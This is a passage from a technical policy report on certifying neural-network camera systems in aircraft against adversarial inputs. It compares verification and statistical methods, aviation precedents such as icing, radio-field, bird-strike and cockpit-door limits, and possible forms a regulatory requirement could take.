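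The MLEAP consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, examined these questions for EASA between 2022 and 2024. It concluded that most robustness and stability properties that current technology can verify are local, although some global verification is possible when a model has few enough inputs. It still considered verification worthwhile, provided that applicants define the properties carefully.

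MLEAP compared three groups of methods:

| Methods | What they involve | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Field trials, benchmarks, human judgement of outputs | Show the system working in realistic conditions | Limited confidence; worth considering for less critical uses |
| Statistical | Performance measured over planned test data | Suitable for stability, bias, variance and corner cases | Cannot sample a high-dimensional input space exhaustively |
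| Formal | Solvers and calculated bounds | Stronger evidence of stability and of which outputs are possible | Mostly local; many tools still academic |

MLEAP advised combining statistical and formal methods to cover as much of the input space as is practical. This is sensible for ordinary disturbances, because a statistical test can show how common a weakness is and a proof can rule it out around important images. MLEAP's comparison of methods has no separate entry for resistance to attack. The closest entry is exploring corner cases, for which it rates statistical methods as suitable and formal methods as useful in combination with them. Numalis, a member of the consortium, sells a formal verification tool and so had some interest in the outcome, but the consortium was frank about the limits of such tools.

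Another way to cover the whole domain is to describe images with a few numbers. The taxiing benchmark in the competition joins a generator, which produces the camera's view, to the controller that steers the aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof over a range of those inputs covers every image the generator can produce from that range.

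This comes much closer to a claim about an ODD, but the proof covers only views that the generator can produce. It would not cover a printed sheet unless the developers had built sheets into the generator. They could add the sheet's pattern as further inputs, though each added detail would make the problem larger again.

### Estimating a failure rate from trials

Authorities already use failure rates for equipment, so an applicant might prefer to show that the vision system fails rarely enough. Suppose the true failure rate is p per trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

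**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

To support a failure rate of one in 10 million, the applicant needs about 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises that number to about 47 million. In the next table, each flight hour counts as one trial, and the assumed fleet is 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
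|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (Major) | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (Hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (Catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The evidence would have to exist before the fleet could enter service, and each retrained model would need its own trials. Simulation can supply many more trials, but the result then also depends on how well the simulator represents real flight.

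Images are poor units for this calculation because images from the same approach are so similar. Durand, Dubois and Moss set aside 3,488 real images from nine flights to test a runway detector. If the detector made no errors and every image counted as an independent trial, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.09%. If each flight counted as one trial, the exact bound would be 28%. The right figure is presumably between the two, and even 0.09% is above their example target of one failure in 10,000 approaches (0.01%).

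Durand and colleagues therefore used Bayesian safety validation, which needs far fewer tests. It fits a simple model of where the detector fails, uses that model to choose the next test, and estimates the overall failure rate. Their demonstration varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, or 58 times the target. They deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant might do next, such as switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

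The method needs fewer trials because it assumes that similar operating conditions tend to give similar results. That assumption is plausible for distance and angle, but it makes the method unsuitable for adversarial examples, which can be isolated failures next to images that the network handles well. Durand and colleagues also sample operating conditions instead of pixels.

An applicant could combine sampling with proofs by drawing images at random from the ODD and having a verifier check the neighbourhood of each. If all n neighbourhoods passed, the 3/n rule would bound the share of ordinary images that have an adversarial example within the perturbation set. For the Airbus classifier, 24 of 1,097 images failed at a brightness limit of 0.1, which gives an upper bound of about 3.1%. This bound assumes the images are independent, although they came from videos and may include several views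 of the same object. It also does not account for the 48 images whose analysis timed out.

Reaching one in 10 million this way would take 30 million proofs without a counterexample. At 80 seconds each, one machine would need about 76 years, so a thousand machines could do it in a month. For a network this small, the applicant would find it harder to collect 30 million independent images and build a far more robust network than to get enough computing time.

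### Giving an attack a probability

This arithmetic does not bound the risk from someone who chooses the input. The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs arise in the same way as the test inputs, and Cima and colleagues say that performance guarantees require inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. An attacker deliberately breaks that condition. Even if the linear detector processed 10¹⁴ randomly disturbed images without an error, which would support a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, it could still fail every time someone applied the right pattern.

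An obvious remedy is to split the risk into two parts:

**harmful events per flight hour = λ × q**

Here λ is the number of attacks per flight hour and q is the chance that an attack succeeds. If q is 10% and the target is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, λ can be at most 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or three attacks a year across the example fleet.

Nobody can measure the attack rate λ well enough to show this. A year without attacks on the fleet would give an upper bound of that size only if the rate stayed constant. Attackers may begin when the system becomes common, when a war starts, or when someone publishes a method that works, and nobody can predict those decisions from past flights. The rate of satellite interference, for example, has already changed quickly.

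The chance of success, q, is almost as hard to estimate. A test team can report how often its own attacks work, but a real attacker may have more skill or time. The two factors also depend on each other, since a network that is easy to fool is a more attractive target. Even a correct average would not show clusters of flights misled by the same sheet.

An assessor could set the attack probability to 1, in line with security methods that leave likelihood out for critical assets. The safety case then depends entirely on whether an attack would succeed. A proof helps because it holds for every change in the perturbation set, whatever the attacker's motive or skill, so it removes λ from the calculation for the images it covers. The applicant still has to account for the images it doesn't cover, which brings probability back into the calculation.

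Certification accepts some evidence that isn't a rate. It deals with software mistakes by requiring rigorous development, so an authority could accept attack tests and local proofs as part of learning assurance without converting them into failures per hour. That would avoid false precision, but the authority would have to judge how many proofs are enough without a target.

### Bounds on adversarial risk

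Recent work in statistics partly solves the problem of λ. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial risk as the probability that an ordinary data point has at least one permitted change that makes the prediction wrong. This definition assumes that an attack always happens and always uses the worst permitted change. Only the ordinary conditions are left to chance, and an applicant can sample those.

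Their main example is a predictor that gives a band of values instead of a single number, and fails if the true value lies outside it. The user chooses the region A of changes to consider around each data point. After training on N points, the user counts those whose region extends beyond the band, together with those that touch its edge during training. This count, k, is the "adversarial complexity". Campi and colleagues prove that

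**P( L(k) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ U(k) ) ≥ 1 − β**

where L and U are bounds calculated from k, N and β, and β is the accepted chance of having drawn a misleading training set. Both bounds approach k/N as N grows. The user doesn't need to know how the data are distributed, and doesn't need separate test data. The upper bound also holds for changes stronger than those the developers trained against, so they can see how the risk rises as an attacker becomes more capable.

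Campi and colleagues tested the method on flights of a remotely piloted NASA model, a 5.5% scale airliner that pilots deliberately stalled. The predictor estimates the lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the aircraft produces, from the angles of attack and sideslip. They trained it on 1,350 points from 12 flights and checked it on four others. The "adversarial" changes represented variation between flights rather than attacks on the aircraft.

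| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Width parameter of the prediction band | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Adversarial complexity k | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on adversarial risk (β = 10⁻⁴) | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Estimate from the other flights | 7.6% | 1.36% |

Robust training made the band 18% wider and cut the upper bound to about a quarter. The two estimates from the other flights are rough, but both fell within the bounds. Campi and colleagues multiplied the observed error rate by four to represent four draws from each region. They say this overestimates the risk in one respect and underestimates it in another.

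The theorem's conditions would be hard to meet for a landing camera. The data points must be independent, and video frames are not. In the NASA example, the researchers picked 1,350 points at random from 36,006 to come close to independence. Training must also solve a convex optimisation problem, roughly one with no false minima where training could get stuck, but training a deep network is not a convex problem. A developer might train most of the network on other data, freeze that part, and fit only the last layer by convex optimisation. Counting k would then require checking every permitted change to each training image, so the verifier would be needed again and its limits would still apply.

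The paper's risk bounds are also far from aviation's targets. Even in the best case, a complexity of zero, its explicit formula with β at 10⁻⁴ gives an upper bound of about 23/N, where N is the number of independent data points. Supporting a risk of one in 10 million would therefore take about 230 million of them.

Adversarial risk is an average over ordinary conditions, but an attacker also chooses where to strike. Suppose the landing aid had an adversarial risk of 3%, and the vulnerable images all came from approaches to a few airports with worn markings. An attacker with a copy of the network could find those airports and lay the sheet at one of them, where nearly every approach would be vulnerable. To limit that danger, the applicant would need a separate bound for each runway, supported by enough independent data from that runway.

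## Precedents in aviation rules and the forms a requirement could take

An authority that adopted the claim about the printed sheet would have to pick a figure such as 200 square metres and defend it. Authorities have set limits like this before. Large aeroplanes already have to cope with fixed amounts of ice, radio energy, bird impact and gunfire, and the applicant doesn't have to estimate how often any of them will occur. None of these limits concerns cameras or neural networks, but the way engineers chose the numbers is a useful guide to how a rule for vision systems could look.

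### Ice

The icing limits are in Appendix C of CS-25, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes. They have kept broadly the same form since US authorities developed them in 1955, according to *Icing Certification*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary. *Part I* of the appendix describes icing clouds by their water content, droplet size and temperature. "Continuous maximum" icing represents layered cloud with a standard width of 32.2 km, and "intermittent maximum" icing represents cumulus cloud 4.8 km wide. Graphs from technical notes by NACA, NASA's predecessor, give the water content to assume for each droplet size and temperature. The take-off limit is 0.35 grams of water per cubic metre, in droplets 20 microns across, at −9 °C.

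The applicant must consider the full range of these icing conditions and find the ice build-up that most harms the aeroplane's performance or handling in each phase of flight. This is a worst-case search, but over only a few variables.

EASA's CS 25.1419, in the group of rules beginning with *CS 25.1411 General*, applies only to applicants who want approval to fly in icing conditions. For Appendix O, a newer envelope that covers larger droplets, these applicants can choose whether their aeroplane will operate in all of the conditions, operate in some and leave the others, or detect them and leave safely. Even so, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* describes every current way of showing compliance as a significant, perhaps insurmountable, challenge. An authority can therefore define an envelope precisely before anyone has a practical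 way to show compliance with it.

### Radio fields

Powerful radio and radar transmitters can disrupt aircraft electronics. In 1990 an airship crossed the beam of a Voice of America antenna in North Carolina, lost power in both engines and hit trees during a forced landing. FAA's *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2006), the proposal for the US rule, explains how engineers set the limits:

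1. A US Navy centre divided the spectrum from 10 kHz to 40 GHz into 17 bands and listed the 25 most powerful transmitters in each.
2. It selected the five with the highest peak power and the five with the highest average power, checked that they were operating, and replaced any inside prohibited or restricted airspace.
3. It calculated the field each would produce at an assumed minimum distance from an aircraft in the main beam, and kept the strongest.
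4. A working group of authorities and industry compared the results with European ones and took the higher value in each band.

The group also calculated a worst case for aeroplanes, but didn't use it for certification. Between 4 and 6 GHz, the worst case was a peak of 7,200 volts per metre, while the certification limit is 3,000. The difference is partly due to distance. For most land transmitters more than 3 nautical miles from an airport, the worst case assumed a separation of 500 feet and the certification limit 1,000 feet, and doubling the distance roughly halves the field. The group chose the milder assumptions after a statistical analysis of how aircraft actually fly. It also left out mobile tactical military transmitters and the effect of several antennas acting at once. The limit is severe, but it doesn't cover every field an aircraft could meet, and certainly not one that an attacker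 designed to cause harm.

The evidence an applicant must provide depends on how severe a failure would be. The FAA's final rule, *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2007), requires a function needed for continued safe flight to keep working during and after exposure to radiated fields at the full limit, and the system to recover automatically. For less critical functions, laboratory tests of the equipment at lower levels are enough. EASA's *CS-25 — Amendment 17* (2015) added radiated-field standards to the European specifications, and its *AMC 20-158 Aircraft Electrical and Electronic System High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection* gives an accepted way to comply with CS 25.1317.

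The FAA also proposed not to accept service experience alone as evidence, because a system might have flown for years without being exposed to a strong field.

### Birds

In 1962 a Vickers Viscount flying at 6,000 feet over Maryland struck a swan weighing an estimated 12 to 17 pounds. The impact damaged the tail, and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard. The FAA responded in 1970 by requiring the tail to withstand an 8-pound bird, although one commenter pointed out that this would not have prevented the accident. European authorities chose a 4-pound bird but applied the requirement to the whole aeroplane, as CS 25.631 still does. Under either rule, the applicant must show by tests, or by analysis supported by tests or data from similar structures, that the aeroplane can continue flying and land safely after an impact at its design cruise speed.

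FAA's *Task 1* contains the 2003 report of a working group that spent ten years trying to reconcile the 4-pound and 8-pound bird-strike rules and gave up. The group looked for a firm statistical basis but could not find one. In European records, 1.2% of struck birds weighed more than 4 pounds, compared with 7.2% in American records. The group estimated that a strike would exceed the energy of the 4-pound case about once in 10 million flights, and that of the 8-pound case about once in 100 million. Some argued for one in a billion, as for aircraft systems, but the report notes that engineers have traditionally set structural loads as fixed cases, except for gusts. eCFR's *§ 25.631 Bird strike damage* shows that the United States still had the 8-pound requirement in June 2026.

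The group also disagreed about a way around the rule. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a 4-pound bird carries about 29 kilojoules at 350 knots but only 15 at 250. The manufacturer chooses the design cruise speed. European authorities had added a second test point, at 8,000 feet, to stop manufacturers from choosing a low speed at sea level and raising it just above. But a manufacturer could still keep the speed low up to 8,000 feet and raise it steeply from there, a practice known as "cutback" that satisfies the wording of the rule but weakens the test. A rule for vision systems that lets applicants choose their own perturbation level, as LM-02 does, would encourage the same kind of workaround.

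### The flight-deck door

The door limit is a response to the hijackings of 11 September 2001. According to FAA's *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005), the agency first allowed and then required internal locks on flight-deck doors after the attacks, and in January 2002 it set strength standards for the doors. The law behind those standards, reproduced in the Federal Register (2002), also required crews to keep the doors locked in flight. FAA's *Security Related Considerations in the Design and Operation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) adopted wider international standards for new designs.

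CS 25.795, which is among the rules in EASA's *CS 25.771 Pilot compartment*, applies where operating rules call for a secure door. The door, the bulkhead and any other boundary that people in the cabin can reach must withstand:

- impacts of 300 joules, and a pull of 1,113 newtons on the handle
- a 9 mm full-metal-jacket bullet of 8.0 grams at 436 metres per second
- a .44 Magnum hollow-point bullet of 15.6 grams at the same speed.

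These tests draw on standards from police work. The FAA bases its intrusion test on a 1976 US standard for the physical security of doors, and the guidance on bullets refers to a standard for body armour. Nobody had to estimate how many hijackers would try the door or how many would have guns. The applicant does have to consider many directions of fire, because the FAA's *AC 25.795-2A* (2008) treats any shot from a passenger area as hazardous if it passes through the zone containing the pilots and critical systems.

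### What a fixed limit achieves

A fixed limit gives the applicant a test with a clear result. A company certifying a new door fires the specified bullets at it and doesn't have to estimate the number of armed passengers per flight hour. With a fixed limit for vision systems, applicants wouldn't have to estimate the attack rate λ.

The authority still considers probability, but only once, when it sets the limit. The radiated-field group used flight statistics to reject its own worst case, and the bird-strike group tried to do something similar but failed. For an attack on a camera, an authority would have even less data than the bird-strike group had, so the limit would be largely a judgement. The door figures suggest that authorities can accept this, provided the test is demanding and the same for everyone.

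### An attacker can read the limit

Attackers can adapt to a published certification requirement, whereas natural hazards don't respond to one. Publishing the icing conditions in EASA's Appendix C has no effect on how ice forms. Natural hazards can change for other reasons. The number of Canada geese in the United States has increased twentyfold since 1967, according to the FAA, and they weigh about 8.5 pounds on average, slightly more than the bird in the US rule, but the increase was not a response to the rule. If vision systems had to withstand 200 square metres of printed vinyl, an attacker who knew this could buy 250, or use a projector.

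Authorities also use service records to judge whether limits set for natural hazards are adequate. Several members of the bird-strike group considered one crash in 32 years acceptable. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety against attackers, as the growth in GPS interference showed.

The door rule also guards against an adversary, and anyone can work out from its public figures that a rifle bullet would carry more energy than the test bullets. The fixed limit is still useful because passenger screening restricts what an attacker can bring to the door, and the crew keeps the door locked. A field outside an airport has no such screening, so the usefulness of a published limit on printed vinyl would depend on how much of it people could lay there unnoticed.

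A door that stops a bullet at 436 metres per second should also stop the same bullet at 300, so testing near the top of the range covers most of what lies below. Image patterns can't be ranked this way, because no single pattern is the hardest for every network. A network might work correctly with a large, garish sheet in view but fail on a smaller, duller one. An attacker with a copy of the weights can also try millions of patterns privately before laying a sheet, whereas nobody can practise attacking a locked flight-deck door during a flight.

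A protection that works as intended can also help an attacker. SKYbrary's *Flight Deck Security* covers the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a pilot locked the captain out of the flight deck and flew the aircraft into a mountain. The reinforced door kept out the captain, who might have saved the aircraft. Similarly, a check that withdraws landing guidance whenever a camera and satellite navigation disagree could help an attacker who only wanted to close an airport.

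Another part of the same rule covers chemical oxygen generators that somebody could turn into a weapon. EASA says in its guidance that tamper-resistant fasteners "could likely be overcome given enough time", so a generator in a lavatory also needs a tamper-resistant alarm that lets the crew intervene before the attack succeeds. This is a better model for vision systems than the bullet test, because EASA assumes that the barrier will eventually fail.

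The door rule therefore answers only part of the adaptation objection. It shows that authorities will certify equipment against a fixed version of a deliberate attack. But the rule works because access is restricted and the physics is predictable, and an attack on a camera image may not meet either condition.

### Proof over a standard set of physical changes

Under the rule closest to Appendix C, the authority would publish a table of ranges for brightness, contrast, visibility, blur and camera movement, and require applicants to prove that a vision system's output stays acceptable throughout each range. Elboher and colleagues and Durand and colleagues have published sets of such ranges. A standard table for all applicants is a hypothetical introduced here for comparison, not a published proposal.

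This would satisfy people who want a worst-case safety requirement for ordinary flight. Sceptics could accept it too because it doesn't cover attackers, but that omission would disappoint anyone worried about patterns painted to fool the vision system.

The authority would need measurements of daylight, haze and aircraft movement to justify the ranges, as NACA's data justify the icing graphs. The applicant would supply a solver's proofs for a required sample of images. Such proofs are feasible today only for small networks or narrow ranges. Appendix O shows the risk of publishing a table that nobody can meet. It also suggests that an applicant who could not supply proofs for the full range could instead show that the system detects the remaining conditions and withdraws its guidance in time.

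An applicant could game the rule by choosing easy images, or by lowering their resolution until the proof was easy but distant runways were hard to see. If the rule counted only wrong guidance as a failure, a network could also pass by reporting "no runway" whenever its confidence was low. The authority would therefore have to set the image sample and resolution, and require the system to give guidance on a minimum share of ordinary approaches.

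### A prescribed adversarial test campaign

An authority could build on EASA's LM-13 and IS-03 and the test structure in CEN-CENELEC's draft security standard by requiring tests against a set list of attacks, with a minimum search effort for each. It could also revise the list on a schedule and retest aircraft already in service, which is this report's own addition.

People who treat adversarial examples as a security risk would be most satisfied, because the tests could be based on what real attackers do. The evidence would be a record of each attack, the knowledge and computing time it used, and the largest error it caused in the complete system. Some attacks would have to use printed objects and a real camera.

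Authorities can already respond to new discoveries with airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA issued three in response to radiated-field effects between 1991 and 1998, and it could do the same if researchers published an attack that worked on an approved landing aid. Old approvals are harder to deal with. The FAA let applicants keep using certain electronics approved under earlier radiated-field conditions for five years, provided the design had not changed in a way that affected its immunity. That was reasonable for radio fields, but the longer a network stays unchanged, the more time attackers have had to study its weights.

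Developers could train a network on the published attacks and leave it vulnerable to others. They could also hide weaknesses from the test by rounding every pixel to a few levels. Projected gradient descent then fails because tiny changes have no effect, even if larger ones still fool the network. Both tricks would be harder if independent testers used some unpublished attacks. Applicants would probably object, since they normally know every test in advance.

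### A rule for the whole system

A rule could require that an adversarial input to one camera cannot by itself cause a Hazardous or Catastrophic outcome, without setting requirements for the neural network itself. This wording is also the report's own, but it builds on the call by Daedalean and the FAA for an independent check and on the single-failure principle in EASA's workshop slides.

Some aviation rules start by assuming that damage has occurred. EASA has applicants assume that pilots have lost the view through one windshield panel, whichever it is, and show that they can still land using the others. CS 25.795 also requires redundant flight-critical systems on larger aeroplanes to be physically separated where practicable, by up to 1.54 metres, so that a single bomb is less likely to destroy both. The bird-strike group rejected a similar proposal, which would have assumed a certain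 amount of damage without specifying a bird's weight or speed, because the group foresaw great difficulties in implementing something so new.

For the landing aid, the applicant would replace the network's output with false positions of every size and direction, including slow drifts, and show that the aircraft stayed safe. The applicant would not need to find the input pattern that could cause each error. This would suit supporters of the security approach, and it would satisfy much of the worst-case camp's concern about wrong guidance without requiring a proof of how the network responds to pixel changes. A sceptic might accept it as an extension of the rule on single failures.

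A careless reading of "camera" would count Paul and colleagues' three cameras as independent, although a false centreline painted on the runway would mislead them all. The rule should treat all sensors that depend on the same altered scene as one. Applicants could also weaken the rule by classifying an outcome as Major, or by relying on a pilot who can't see the ground at night. Satellite navigation shouldn't count as the independent check on a system that the company sells for use during GPS jamming.

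A traffic detector could not meet the rule without a second sensor to check it, so the authority would have to require that sensor or refuse to approve the function.

### Exclusion with operating limits

EASA already partly excludes machine learning by temporarily refusing to accept it at levels A and B, though not because of attacks. A fuller exclusion would not require evidence that a vision system withstands adversarial inputs, but would confine the system to conditions in which a pilot can catch its errors, such as daylight approaches to runways with approach-slope lights. The use of these limits specifically to protect against attack is hypothetical.

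In a close parallel from the radiated-field record, certain radio signals could make one attitude system give misleading information, and the FAA let operators either modify and inspect the wiring or display a placard restricting the aircraft to visual flight, generally by day. Similarly, an applicant who doesn't want icing approval needn't show that the aeroplane can operate in ice.

The sceptic would prefer this rule. The applicant would need evidence that the severity class is right and that crews notice wrong guidance, perhaps from simulator trials in which the guidance drifts without warning. The limits can't refer to attacks directly, because crews can't check for printed sheets in advance, as they can check a forecast for ice. Instead, the limits have to require daylight and a visible runway as proxies for the crew's ability to recover.

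The main way to get around an exclusion is to weaken it gradually, by citing an uneventful record in daylight to win approval for night operations and later for automatic landing. The obvious safeguard is to refuse to accept service experience alone, as the FAA does for radiated fields.

### Scaling and revising the rules

The radiated-field rule sets stricter requirements for systems whose failure would be more severe. The steps in the next table apply that idea to vision systems, but no authority has proposed them.

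| Form of rule | Level D | Level C | Levels B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over physical changes | Tests at the ends of each range | Proof over moderate ranges for sampled images | Proof over full ranges for images from the whole ODD |
| Adversarial test campaign | Applicant's own tests, without the weights | Applicant's tests, with the weights | Independent attacks on the complete system, repeated in service |
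| Rule for the whole system | Not needed | Pilot may act as the check if trials support it | Automatic check that doesn't depend on the altered scene |
| Exclusion | Note in the flight manual | Daylight and a visible runway | No approval |

Proof and testing become much more expensive toward the right of the table, while exclusion becomes cheaper for the applicant but more functions are lost. The effect of the system-level rule changes most abruptly, because it is small until a failure becomes Hazardous. An authority could also combine forms, for instance by requiring proof of robustness to changes in light and a system-level check against deception.

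Whichever form it chose, the authority would have to decide where to specify the numerical values. The working group agreed on its radiated-field values in November 1997, but the FAA's rule took effect in 2007 and EASA added its standards in 2015. Such a delay matters more for attacks than for transmitters, because attacks could change many times in ten years. The rule could contain the durable part of a requirement, such as the largest acceptable position error. The list of attacks and the reference attacker's resources could go in the accepted means of compliance, which the authority can revise more easily.
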